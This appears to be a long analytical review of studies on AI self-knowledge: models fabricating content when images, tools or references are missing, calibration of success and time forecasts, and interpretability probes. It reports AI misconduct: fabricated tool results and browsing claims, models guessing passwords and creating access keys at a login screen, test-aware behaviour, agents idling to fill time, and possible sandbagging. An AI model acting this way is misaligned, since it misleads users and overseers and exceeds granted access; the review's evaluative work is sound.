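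OpenAI then compared GPT-5 Thinking with its predecessor, o3, in similar situations. For the missing-image test, it removed all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts. The first three rows below give the share of responses that OpenAI classed as deceptive. The fourth gives the share of questions where the model should have abstained but didn't, and the fifth gives the share of short factual questions it answered wrongly without web access.

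| | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing image | 87% | 9% | 90% |
| Broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% | 82% |
| Impossible coding tasks | 47% | 17% | 64% |
| Failure to abstain (AbstentionBench) | 56% | 47% | 16% |
| Wrong answers (SimpleQA) | 46% | 40% | 13% |

In the coding test, results improved on 10 of the 11 types of obstacle. OpenAI published no results for a version of GPT-5 without the special training, so the table can't show how much of the improvement came from that training. But the largest reductions are in the three tests that most resemble the training tasks, as one would expect if the training was responsible.

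AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko and colleagues created in 2025, consists of questions that a model should decline because they are underspecified, ill-posed or impossible to answer. OpenAI reports recall, the share of these questions on which the model abstains. GPT-5 Thinking scored 0.53 and the older o3 scored 0.44, so GPT-5 Thinking still tried to answer nearly half of them. Recall does not measure how often a model declines questions it should answer.

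The contrast with the missing-image test is even sharper on SimpleQA, where GPT-5 Thinking answered 55% of the questions correctly, answered 40% wrongly and abstained on the other 5%. It therefore declined only about one in nine of the questions it did not answer correctly, yet it avoided a deceptive answer to 91% of the questions about missing charts. One likely reason is that training can teach a model to respond to a visible gap in its input, such as a missing chart, but the model gets a much weaker signal when it doesn't know a fact.

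### Whether "deception" is the right word

OpenAI defines deception as misrepresenting the model's reasoning or actions, and the definition does not require intent. It fits the broken browser test well, because a model that receives an error message and then claims to have found information online has misrepresented its actions.

OpenAI's definition of deception fits the missing chart less well. If a model notes in its reasoning that there is no chart but still gives a value from it, the reply misrepresents the reasoning. But if the model also describes a chart in its reasoning, the reply matches the reasoning and need not be deceptive by that definition. Asadi and colleagues found that reasoning about missing images often contained visual descriptions that looked no different from those written about real ones. OpenAI's figure of 87% for o3 does not separate these cases, and OpenAI also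 describes the same failures as cases where models "hallucinate answers."

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 instead uses the term *situational hallucinations* for errors about the model's own situation, and treats them as a problem of self-awareness. The term doesn't suggest intent, but treating the errors this way assumes a cause. A model might detect that an attachment is missing and still describe it because training rewarded descriptions. "Fabrication" is a better word for the replies because it doesn't assume a cause.

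### Anthropic's missing tools and missing references

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a test of *input hallucinations*, a model's claims to have content or tools that are absent from its input. The test used two sets of 500 prompts. In one set, the user asks the model to run code, read a file, execute a shell command or query a database, but the model has no tool for this. In the other, the prompt refers to something missing, such as an attachment, an earlier conversation or the text for an unfilled template slot.

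When a tool is missing, a reply fails if it makes up the tool's output and leads the user to believe the tool ran. A good reply states that the tool is unavailable and may suggest a command for the user to run. When a reference is missing, the model should ask for it.

Anthropic found that earlier models often wrote both a tool request and a made-up result, in the format of a real exchange with a tool. A model can do this when no tool is connected to supply a real result.

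The June card for Mythos 5 gives the share of prompts on which each model avoided a fabrication.

| | Missing tools | Missing references |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95% | 91% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 87% | 82% |

The April card said Mythos Preview "consistently" stated that it lacked the tool. "Usually" would have been more accurate, because its 85% rate means it fabricated a result for about 75 of the 500 prompts.

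Mythos 5 invented a missing reference 18% of the time, compared with 6% for Mythos Preview. With 500 prompts in a set, chance could easily produce a gap of up to about four points, but not one of twelve. Anthropic suggests that Mythos 5 is more inclined to attempt an answer than to decline, which also helped it answer more factual questions correctly. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same tendency should also have produced more fabricated tool results, yet Mythos 5 did about as well as Mythos Preview when tools were missing.

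These percentages don't estimate how often the errors occur in ordinary use. Anthropic chose prompts on which an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had tended to fabricate. That makes Opus 4.6 look worse than the other models, so Anthropic warns against reading too much into its score.

### Working around a missing password

A model that lacks something it needs may also try to get it without permission. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes computer tasks that began at a login screen. The models had no username or password, so a sound response would have been to stop and ask for them. Every production Claude model that Anthropic tested tried to guess the credentials in every run. Mythos 5.1 tried more serious workarounds in about 20% of its runs.

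Anthropic built this test after finding a fault in its own training. A small share of the training tasks had the same login screen and also lacked the credentials. The software rewarded completed tasks, so it favored runs in which the model guessed a common password or even created new access keys. OpenAI's training on impossible tasks did the opposite, rewarding the model for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Anthropic's model went on to behave the same way in computer tasks outside the faulty set. Anthropic then audited its computer-use tasks, found that about half of them rewarded or allowed some form of cheating, and temporarily removed those from future training.

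The episode is unusually direct evidence about rewards in a released model, because the developer could trace what the training had rewarded. But it concerns actions rather than false statements, and it does not show that a similar fault caused models to invent images.

### Why the same model gets such different scores

GPT-5 is one of the models that produced mirages on Phantom-0, where the average rate was above 60%. In OpenAI's own missing-image test, GPT-5 Thinking answered deceptively 9% of the time. Several differences between the tests could explain this gap.

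OpenAI's test closely resembled the training it had just given the model, whereas Phantom-0 included subjects such as handwritten notes and floor plans. OpenAI tested a version that reasons before answering, while Asadi and colleagues also ran GPT models with reasoning turned off. The scoring rules may also differ. On Phantom-0, any reply that neither mentioned a missing image nor showed uncertainty counted against the model, and OpenAI has not published its exact rule for classing answers about missing charts as deceptive.

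All these tests use prompts that presuppose the missing item, which is realistic because a person who forgets to attach a photo will write as if it were there. But unlike the question "What does this X-ray show?", a prompt that falsely lists one attachment gives the model conflicting evidence, and a good reply would point out the conflict. Rates from prompts with a false attachment count shouldn't be used to estimate what happens when somebody forgets a file.

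To test how models handle false premises, Anthropic asks directly whether a made-up concept exists, then asks how people usually apply it. The model passes only if it rejects the concept both times. A similar pair of questions about a missing image would test whether models can detect that it is missing but still answer as if they had seen it. None of the missing-image tests described here includes such a pair.

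Indirect questions can reveal errors that direct ones miss. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 would admit to being an AI when its system prompt gave it a human identity. When users mostly asked outright, it admitted this in 99% of cases. In a harder set, users asked it to do things like confirm its professional credentials or agree to meet in person, and it admitted to being an AI in only 58% of cases. The harder set also had stronger instructions to stay in character, so the wording of the questions explains only part of the drop.

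OpenAI and Anthropic also test their own models, choose the prompts and decide which results to publish. They know more about their models than outsiders do, and Anthropic published the poor result for Mythos 5. But a developer can also train a model on tasks like those in its test, as OpenAI did. The test can then show whether the training worked, but it is less useful for predicting how the model will handle unfamiliar gaps. The Stanford researchers had no product to defend, but they too used an OpenAI model as the judge, including for replies from OpenAI's models.

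### Models that notice a test

A model may behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. Anthropic looks for this with tools that interpret a model's internal activity. For Claude Mythos 5.2, announced in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), these tools linked awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43% of transcripts from an automated audit. The figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Claude Opus 5.

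These numbers appear in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A count of affected transcripts doesn't show how much, or in which direction, this awareness changes what Mythos 5.2 does, and the post mainly criticizes Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of either.

Recognizing a test could make a model better or worse at noticing that an image is missing. If the model recognizes a test of honesty, it may look harder for what is missing and score better than it would with a real user. If it recognizes an ordinary image benchmark, it may assume that the image is there, because benchmark questions normally come with one. The Stanford results offer some support for the second possibility, since typical benchmark instructions raised the rate of mirages. Asadi and colleagues also found that naming the benchmark improved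 Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images. Researchers could compare the two effects by asking the same question in a benchmark format and in a casual conversation.

### Which errors are becoming rarer

The strongest evidence of improvement comes from tests involving tools and impossible tasks. GPT-5 Thinking made far fewer false claims than o3 in both situations, and Opus 4.8 fabricated fewer tool results than Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 lost most of that improvement, so progress has not been steady from one Claude model to the next.

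Broader tests of Anthropic's models later showed a similar pattern. Anthropic checked training episodes for final reports that contradicted what the model had done. On tasks the models shared, it found such reports in 0.59% of episodes for Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. Most of these tasks were presumably possible, which helps explain why the rates are much lower than GPT-5 Thinking's 17% on impossible coding tasks.

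Results are mixed for missing images and other references. OpenAI's test shows a very large reduction between two of its models, but the high rates on Phantom-0 came from models released after o3. Mythos 5 also did worse on missing references than the Claude models before it. The September card for Mythos 5.1 does not report results for the two sets of 500 prompts, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic reversed that decline.

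That card does include a score for "input hallucination," which Anthropic defines as making up or misrepresenting the contents of files, tool outputs or earlier messages. Mythos 5.1 did significantly better on it than earlier models. A model could do badly on this measure by misquoting a file it has. The score is an average over about 4,100 simulated sessions, many of which gave the model no opportunity to make the error, and another Claude model judged them. It is evidence of progress on a related problem, but it doesn't show how often the model makes things up when an attachment is missing.

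Models have improved least when a needed fact is missing. GPT-5 Thinking was only slightly better than o3 at declining questions it could not answer. Anthropic's models have recently begun to answer more often. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 improved on factual tests mainly by abstaining when it was unsure, whereas Mythos 5 improved by getting more answers right. Mythos 5 also gave more wrong answers than Opus 4.8 on three of the four tests. On a factual test in September, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right and more wrong answers, so its overall score was about the same.

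## Tests that ask models what they can do and how long it will take

Before handing a task to a model, a user may want to ask whether the model can do it, how likely it is to succeed and how long it will need. Researchers have asked models these questions in several studies, most of which compared the answers with what the models then did.

### Whether a task is possible

In *Line of Duty*, Kale and Nadadur (2025) had five models each write 450 tasks they considered feasible and 450 they considered infeasible for a specific reason, such as missing context or too much computation. The researchers later gave each model back 400 of each kind and told it to answer each task or reject it with a reason.

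The highest agreement between the two judgments was 80%, which GPT-4o reached with one style of prompt and Mistral Large with another. Every model was therefore inconsistent on at least 20% of its own tasks. (The abstract says leading models are unsure of their abilities "more than 80% of the time," which seems to confuse agreement with disagreement.) The inconsistencies include cases where a model rejected a task both times but for different reasons. Nobody checked whether the models could do the tasks, so a model could score well by making the same mistake twice.

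Models were especially unreliable at recognizing problems with a task's context. GPT-4o wrote tasks meant to be impossible because their context was missing or incoherent, but later rejected only 36% of them on those grounds. The figure was 17% for Mistral Large and 83% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models also tended to blame their own abilities when the real problem was the context.

Kale and Nadadur also report strong overconfidence about abilities. Their measure is

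(o − c) ÷ the larger of o and c

where o is the share of "feasible" tasks that the model later rejected, and c is the share of "infeasible" tasks that it later answered. Three models got the maximum score of 1. But the score is 1 whenever c is zero and o is not, even if o is tiny. It shows which kind of error was more common, not how common either was.

In the follow-up study *Mirage of Mastery* (2026), Kale had four models write problems in science, technology, engineering and medicine that they were confident of solving. Kale then replaced technical terms, translated the instructions into German, French or Spanish, and changed the numbers by about 15%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rejected 46% of its altered problems as infeasible, Mistral Large 58%, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 79% each.

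Kale concludes that the models had mistaken memorized solutions for an ability to reason. The experiment doesn't establish this, because only the altered problems went into the final test. Models in *Line of Duty* often rejected their own tasks even when unaltered, so the changes may explain only part of the effect. Experts also checked that the altered problems were still solvable. If the models could have solved them, the rejections were under-claiming and the original confidence was justified.

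To find out whether a model judges its own ability correctly, researchers have to compare its judgments with its answers. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *AwarenessBench* with 453 very hard multiple-choice questions. After a model answered each question, they asked it in a separate conversation whether it could solve that question. The model scored a point if it said yes and had answered correctly, or if it said no and had answered incorrectly.

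This score mixes self-knowledge with ability. A model that answers 70% of the questions correctly can score 70 by always replying yes, and one that answers 40% correctly can score 60 by always replying no. Neither has to distinguish the questions it can answer from those it can't. A fairer measure would count only the points a model scores above the best it could get by always giving the same reply.

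Li, Xu and colleagues also tested 36 people. Even the lowest-scoring of three groups beat the median model by 50.6% on self-awareness overall. But this is weak evidence that people know their limits better than models do. People answered only 15 of the questions about the limits of their knowledge. On another self-awareness task, recognizing one's own writing, the researchers gave people full marks because three pilot participants had made no mistakes.

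### Predicting success on coding tasks

Asking a model for a probability of success, rather than a yes or no, lets researchers measure calibration and discrimination separately. The most thorough study of this kind is *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025). In the first of its three experiments, models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their chances of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks. The researchers turned reasoning off because a model could otherwise have solved the task in its hidden chain of thought before giving its estimate.

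Every model overestimated its success rate. Within the Claude family, overconfidence fell steadily as general capability rose. The Llama and GPT families showed no such trend.

The results were different for discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to the tasks a model would solve. Most models did better than chance, but most Claude models did worse than several Llama and GPT models. Claude was again the only family that improved with capability. Users could therefore have preferred different models depending on whether they wanted a realistic average or wanted to know which tasks not to give the model.

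### Accepting a job when failure costs money

In the second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine coding contracts in a row. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it earned $1 for a correct program or lost $1 for an incorrect one, and it learned the result. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them on average. Accepting every contract or declining every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while a model that could predict its success perfectly would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

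Suppose a model says it has an 80% chance of success. If it cares only about the average outcome, it should accept, because its expected profit is

0.8 × $1 − 0.2 × $1 = $0.60

But suppose it actually solves only 40% of the tasks to which it gives an 80% chance. Its real average profit on them is

0.4 × $1 − 0.6 × $1 = −$0.20

Barkan and colleagues found that all the models made roughly rational decisions about what to accept, given their own estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high.

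The models were also averse to risk, which helps explain how some of them learned from failure. For example, a model that could gain or lose $1 on a contract might accept only when it estimated at least a 70% chance of success. At exactly 70% it would be indifferent, so it must weigh a loss about 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or 2.3, times as heavily as an equal gain. It would accept at 80% but decline at 65%, even though by its own estimate accepting would still earn it 30 cents on average. A modest fall in confidence can therefore greatly reduce the number of contracts it accepts.

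Claude Sonnet 3.5 behaved much like this. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half of the offers, and its profits had risen, though its stated chances of success had fallen only somewhat. It made more money because it took fewer jobs, and it did not get better at choosing between them. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also increased their profits considerably, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior and continued to earn roughly nothing. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models. At the end, every model still predicted success more than half the time, despite having failed half of the tasks it had tried.

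### How much "rational" means here

Barkan and colleagues based their finding about rational decisions on two checks. They first looked for a threshold that separated accepted contracts from declined ones, and found that nearly all decisions fitted one. They let the threshold vary with the model's profit so far and chose the best-fitting value, which makes the fit look somewhat better than it would on new decisions.

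They then calculated how much value each model seemed to place on money. Let u(w) be the value of a total profit of w dollars, and t the threshold at that profit. A model at its threshold is indifferent between accepting and declining, so

t × u(w + 1) + (1 − t) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

The researchers treat it as a sign of rationality that u(w) always rose with profit. But the equation can be rearranged as

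u(w + 1) − u(w) = [(1 − t) ÷ t] × [u(w) − u(w − 1)]

For any threshold between 0 and 1, the first bracket on the right is positive. If one extra dollar has positive value, then every extra dollar does. The researchers set u(0) to 0 and u(1) to 1, so the values had to rise and this check could not have failed.

The model also wrote its chance of success immediately before its decision, and a model that has just written "90%" is likely to continue with "yes." The experiment shows that stated confidence and decisions agree, but it is weaker evidence that both come from an underlying judgment about the task.

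### Forecasts during the work

A model might judge its chances better once it has seen the code. In the third experiment, ten models worked on 499 software problems, with up to 70 tool calls per problem. After every call, the model estimated its chance of eventually solving the problem.

All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. Barkan and colleagues compared each model's first estimate with its last and found that discrimination improved significantly for only four of the ten: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 with reasoning off. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

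The Sonnet models' discrimination rose early in the work and then fell below its starting level. At first, their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they would solve, which separated those tasks from the rest. Then their confidence rose gradually on the tasks they would fail, and the difference shrank. Any progress seems to have raised their estimates, including progress toward a wrong solution.

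Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested three newer models on 100 harder software problems. For each problem, one agent wrote the solution and separate agents built on the same model estimated the chance of success. One made its estimate before the work began, and another after reviewing the finished code. None of these agents could run the code. The table uses the post-review estimates for overconfidence and gives discrimination at both stages.

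| | Actual success | Predicted after review | Overconfidence | Discrimination before | Discrimination after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 38 points | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 55 points | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 34 points | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Discrimination was slightly worse for all three models after they saw the finished code. With only 100 problems, these differences could easily be due to chance, and so could much of the advantage over a coin toss. For example, the uncertainty range for Opus 4.5 before the work runs from 0.49 to 0.78. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates before the work averaged 99%, which left almost no room to mark any task as harder than another.

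Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer. In one case, an agent estimated in advance a 45% chance of success because the solution depended on the exact name of a browser setting. Another agent reviewed the finished code, found that its logic "seems sound" and gave it an 82% chance, but the code failed.

Agents that looked at unfinished work were less confident at later stages, whereas confidence rose in the earlier study. For Opus 4.5, the average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which was below its actual success rate. The drop did not help to identify failures, because estimates fell slightly further on the problems that Opus 4.5 went on to solve. The two studies used different tasks and models, and Barkan and colleagues questioned the working agent itself, so it isn't clear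 why the results differed.

When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing agents to look for bugs, the agents' estimates fell and their calibration improved. But GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by almost the same amount for working code as for failing code, so subtracting a fixed number from its original estimates would have had much the same effect.

### People and chatbots after a task

People are also overconfident, so it is useful to compare how well they and chatbots correct themselves. Trent Cash and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University asked people and four chatbots to predict their scores on questions about trivia, American football results, the Academy Awards and the meaning of hand-drawn sketches. After answering, both groups estimated how they had done. According to the university's account, Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, both groups expected to do better than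 they did, and their scores were fairly similar.

After the test, only the people adjusted their estimates of how well they had done. Cash gives the example of someone who expects to get 18 questions right, gets 15, and then guesses 16. The chatbots tended, if anything, to become more confident. Google's Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had identified more than 14.

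Gemini was an extreme case. ChatGPT-4 identified 12.5 sketches, about as many as people did, and Anthropic's Sonnet was generally less overconfident than the other chatbots. People also seem to have been better only at estimating their overall performance. Barkan and colleagues report that in the same study, the chatbots were about as good as people or better at giving higher confidence to the questions they got right.

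The researchers collected the data over two years, using new versions of the chatbots as they appeared. All those versions are now old, but the later results from software tasks suggest that newer models still have the problem.

### How long a task will take

A model can misjudge its ability to fix a bug even when it has the bug report. If asked how long the fix will take, it may lack the information it needs, because the time depends on the hardware, the network and how busy the service is. If it also has no clock or record of earlier tasks, its wrong estimates are due to an access limit.

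Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four models to estimate how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks, such as writing a haiku or fixing a memory leak. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the actual time, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. The median estimates of two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, were too short, at 0.55 and 0.78 times the actual time. The paper summarizes the estimates as four to seven times too long, which describes only the two OpenAI models.

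The OpenAI models often gave durations that would suit a person, such as a minute for something they finished in a few seconds. One would expect this if they had learned about durations from people's writing. Making GPT-5 reason for longer brought its estimates closer to the truth. Its median estimate was 7.8 times the actual time at the lowest reasoning setting and 3.8 times at the highest. Garikaparthi attributes this to the tasks taking longer, not to any better awareness of time.

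Garikaparthi also tested whether the models could tell which of two tasks would take longer. They were nearly always right on randomly chosen pairs, because one task often took two to four times as long as the other and the models could identify it by its type. Garikaparthi therefore built 26 harder pairs, including 11 "counter-intuitive" ones in which the task labeled as more difficult took less time.

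GPT-5 was right on only 2 of those 11. Random guessing would do that badly about 3% of the time, so GPT-5 was probably choosing the task that looked harder. The other three models got five or six right, about what guessing would produce. But 11 pairs is a very small sample, and in four of them the two times differed by less than a second. For one pair, the published times give the opposite order. The test shows that apparent difficulty can mislead GPT-5, but it does not invalidate the good results on ordinary pairs.

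Completing a task did not reliably improve models' estimates of how long it had taken. GPT-4o estimated an average of 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8. GPT-5 did better, estimating 32 seconds for tasks that had taken 19, which was closer than its forecasts. But completing both tasks in a pair did not make models better at identifying which had taken longer.

Garikaparthi also tried six longer jobs that required tools, such as building a web page. Afterward, GPT-5 estimated durations that ranged from 0.4 to 28 times the actual time. GPT-4o estimated "30 seconds" for jobs that had run for about ten minutes. Four of GPT-4o's six jobs ended after almost the same time, between 609 and 616 seconds, so a time limit may have stopped them. Six jobs are too few for a useful error rate, and OpenAI has since replaced both models.

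### Judging time from the length of a text

*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* suggests that models have no sense of duration, but an earlier study, *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025), came to nearly the opposite conclusion. The researchers showed six models 300 pairs of chatbot replies and asked which reply in each pair had taken longer to generate. The prompt said that the same system had written both replies at a constant speed. The models were right between 67% and 92% of the time, and accuracy rose to at least 93% for every model when the researchers supplied each reply's token count.

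The two results are compatible. In this experiment, both replies were already in the context, and one was much longer than the other. At a constant speed, the longer reply must have taken more time, so a model could solve the problem by comparing lengths. Before a task begins, the model has no reply to measure and has to guess both how much it will write and how fast.

Wang and colleagues also added timestamps that contradicted the lengths, so that the shorter reply had taken longer. Qwen-2.5-7B then chose correctly only 27% of the time, because it often relied on length instead of the timestamps. The reasoning model QwQ-32B was right 99% of the time.

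The researchers describe their findings as evidence that models can perceive the passage of time, but "infer" would be a better word than "perceive." They also found that models shorten their answers when a user is in a hurry. A model can do this without estimating any duration, because it can learn from human conversation that hurried people want short answers.

### Agents that can check a clock

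Current coding agents can usually run a command that returns the time, so they don't have to judge time by the length of a text. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested three recent agents in October 2026: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The benchmark has 222 tasks, from science questions to research projects lasting many hours. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko provided a clock for the few tasks that came without tools.

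The agents' forecasts were still mostly too long, even though these models are much newer than GPT-5. This error is easier to excuse than a wrong report about work already done, because a clock can't measure how long future work will take.

The agents estimated elapsed time much less accurately when the researchers removed the time cues from the record of a finished run. The typical error grew fivefold for Sol, 2.5-fold for Astra and 1.9-fold for Fable. Most of the increase came from short questions on which the agents had stretched their work to fill a requested time, and the remaining text would give little hint of how long those runs had lasted. This is good evidence that missing information causes such errors, and it fits the case of ChatGPT's voice mode, which had no timer when it reported the length of Husk's run.

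But an agent with a clock may not act on the time it shows. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also told the agents to work for a set time, from about a minute to 60 hours, and counted a run as on time if its length was within 5% of the time requested.

| | On time | Typical error | Change in running time when asked for 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.9 times | 1.9 times as long |
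| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.8 times | 5.0 times as long |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.2 times | 12.1 times as long |

Fable mostly worked for as long as the task needed, whatever the user had asked for. It followed requests more closely on open-ended projects, where there is always something left to improve. Running Fable in OpenAI's software and Astra in Anthropic's changed the results much less than switching models did, so the difference comes mainly from the models.

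A run that ends early does not show that the agent misjudged the time. Fable may have judged the time accurately and stopped because it considered the work finished. Ending on time is not proof of good judgment either, since an agent can simply wait. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers reviewed, the agent appeared to finish and then put itself to sleep until the time was up.

### Whether stronger models judge themselves better

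Stronger models are often less overconfident, partly because they succeed more often. A model that always predicts an 80% chance of success becomes better calibrated as its actual success rate rises toward 80%, even though its predictions have not changed.

In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three open-weight models to predict their success on 100 tasks that involve typing commands into a computer. The strongest, GLM-5.2, is among the best open models at such work. The other two are small enough to run on a consumer device. The average predictions below are each model's success rate plus its overconfidence.

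| | Actual success | Overconfidence | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 points | about 86% |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 points | about 77% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 points | about 80% |

GLM-5.2 was the least overconfident of the three models, even though it made the highest predictions. It looks better calibrated because it solved more tasks. On one task from a harder set, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 solved the task in 26 of 32 attempts, while Qwen3.5-9B never solved it.

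All three models lowered their predictions on the harder set, but by less than their success rates fell, so their overconfidence rose by two or three points.

Suvarna and colleagues also report a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a prediction and the result. Lower is better, and GLM-5.2's score of 0.21 was the best of the three. But predicting GLM-5.2's overall success rate of 73% for every task would have scored about 0.73 × 0.27, or 0.20. By this measure, the model's predictions for each task were slightly less useful than one accurate average.

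Discrimination is a better test of self-knowledge because a higher success rate does not automatically raise it. There is little evidence that it is improving. On short Python tasks, it improved with capability among the Claude models but not among the Llama or GPT models. On harder work, GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 0.51 and 0.64. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) found that a much weaker model's score was not much lower, near chance, before it was trained to predict failure. These scores are not strictly comparable, because any model has less to distinguish when the tasks in a set are similar in difficulty.

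Results from AwarenessBench are also uneven. In its detailed table, Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 66 on self-awareness with reasoning turned off, while the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 53. The exact gap means little, because the category also covers things like whether a model names the same favorite ice cream each time, and the table's overall scores don't match those in the main text.

A low self-estimate may also be strategic. Barkan and colleagues discuss the risk that a model will deliberately underperform on a test, and a model that can do this could also understate its abilities when asked about them.

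None of these studies asked the newest flagship models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, to predict their own success. These models complete many tasks that earlier ones failed, so a new test would need tasks that they still fail about half the time. On easier tasks, a model could seem accurate about its limits just by predicting success every time.

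## Whether models' self-reports draw on their internal states

Qwen3.5-9B predicted an 88% chance of solving a task that it never solved. Its internal activity may have contained no sign of the coming failure, or it may have contained a sign that did not affect the prediction. The prediction would look the same in both cases, so researchers have to examine the model's internal activity to find out which happened.

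A model *introspects* when the internal state it reports causes the report. A model can describe itself correctly without introspecting. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that calls itself a transformer, the usual design for language models, because its developers trained it to say so.

### How researchers read and change internal activity

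A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer updates a vector for every token. Researchers call these vectors *activations*. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict some fact from the activations, such as whether the model's next answer will be wrong. If the probe works on new examples, the activations contain information about that fact, though the model may not use that information.

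A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that rewrites an activation x as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list:

x ≈ a<sub>1</sub>d<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>2</sub>d<sub>2</sub> + …

Each d is a direction, and each a is the amount of it that is present. Many of these directions, or *features*, respond to something a person can name, such as a topic or a tone. To test whether the model uses a feature, researchers can *steer* the model by adding more of the direction while it runs:

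x<sub>new</sub> = x + αd

Here α is the strength of the push. Researchers can also edit the model's parameters so that it can no longer produce the feature. If steering with the feature changes the model's answers but a similar push along a random feature does not, the feature probably influences those answers.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

The clearest internal signal of a model's limits concerns names. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Google's small open models Gemma 2 2B and 9B about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they left out the rest.

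Each feature's score was the share of known names on which it was active minus the share of unknown names on which it was active. A feature active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. The best features were in the middle layers and distinguished known from unknown names of all four kinds. One was active on "Yellow Submarine" and another on the invented "Turquoise Submarine." Features for unknown names were also more active on songs released after the models' training data ended, so the signal seems to cover facts too recent for the models to have learned.

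The researchers then steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B while it answered 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model decline nearly all of them, and removing the feature made it decline far fewer. The "unknown" feature could also make the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had declined to discuss before. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

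These pushes were about twice as large as the activations, so they may exaggerate the feature's usual influence. The removal test is better evidence because it adds nothing to the model and still changes how often the model declines. Ferrando and colleagues also found a plausible mechanism. To recall a fact, the model copies information from the position of the name to the position where the answer will begin, and the "unknown" feature reduces the model's attention to the name.

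The same signal had much less effect on what the model said about its own knowledge. When the researchers asked "Are you sure you know" a given player or film, Gemma 2 leaned toward "yes" even for unknown names, and steering changed this only a little. For these models, asking a factual question about a player could be a better test of whether they know the player than asking them directly.

Another feature, in an earlier Gemma chat model, distinguished right answers from wrong ones when the model did not decline to answer, with a discrimination score of 0.73 (0.5 is chance). The feature was also active on ordinary text about undisclosed facts, such as a news report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. The model therefore gave wrong answers even though its activations contained a usable, if imperfect, sign that they might be wrong.

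Ferrando and colleagues caution that this kind of signal may be specific to recalling facts. A model that has it could still lack any signal that an attachment or a tool is missing.

### Recognizing a name without knowing the answer

Anthropic's 2025 study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features for "can't answer" were active by default when a user asked a question, and features for familiar names suppressed them. The model answered a question about Michael Jordan's sport but declined one about Michael Batkin, an invented name. When the researchers changed these features, the model claimed that Batkin played chess.

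This arrangement can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he had not written. His name was probably familiar enough to suppress the default refusal, even though the model could not recall any of his papers. In such a case, the model's signal reflects familiarity with the name rather than the fact.

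The same study compared the model's calculation with its explanation of it. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku used one pathway to estimate the sum and another to work out its last digit, then combined the results to get 95. When asked how it had done this, it described the method taught in school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. The model had not used that method, and its description probably came from the many explanations of addition in its training text.

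A model that cannot report how it added two numbers might still be able to report whether it is likely to get the sum right, because explaining a calculation requires information about its steps, while a warning of failure could depend on a single feature.

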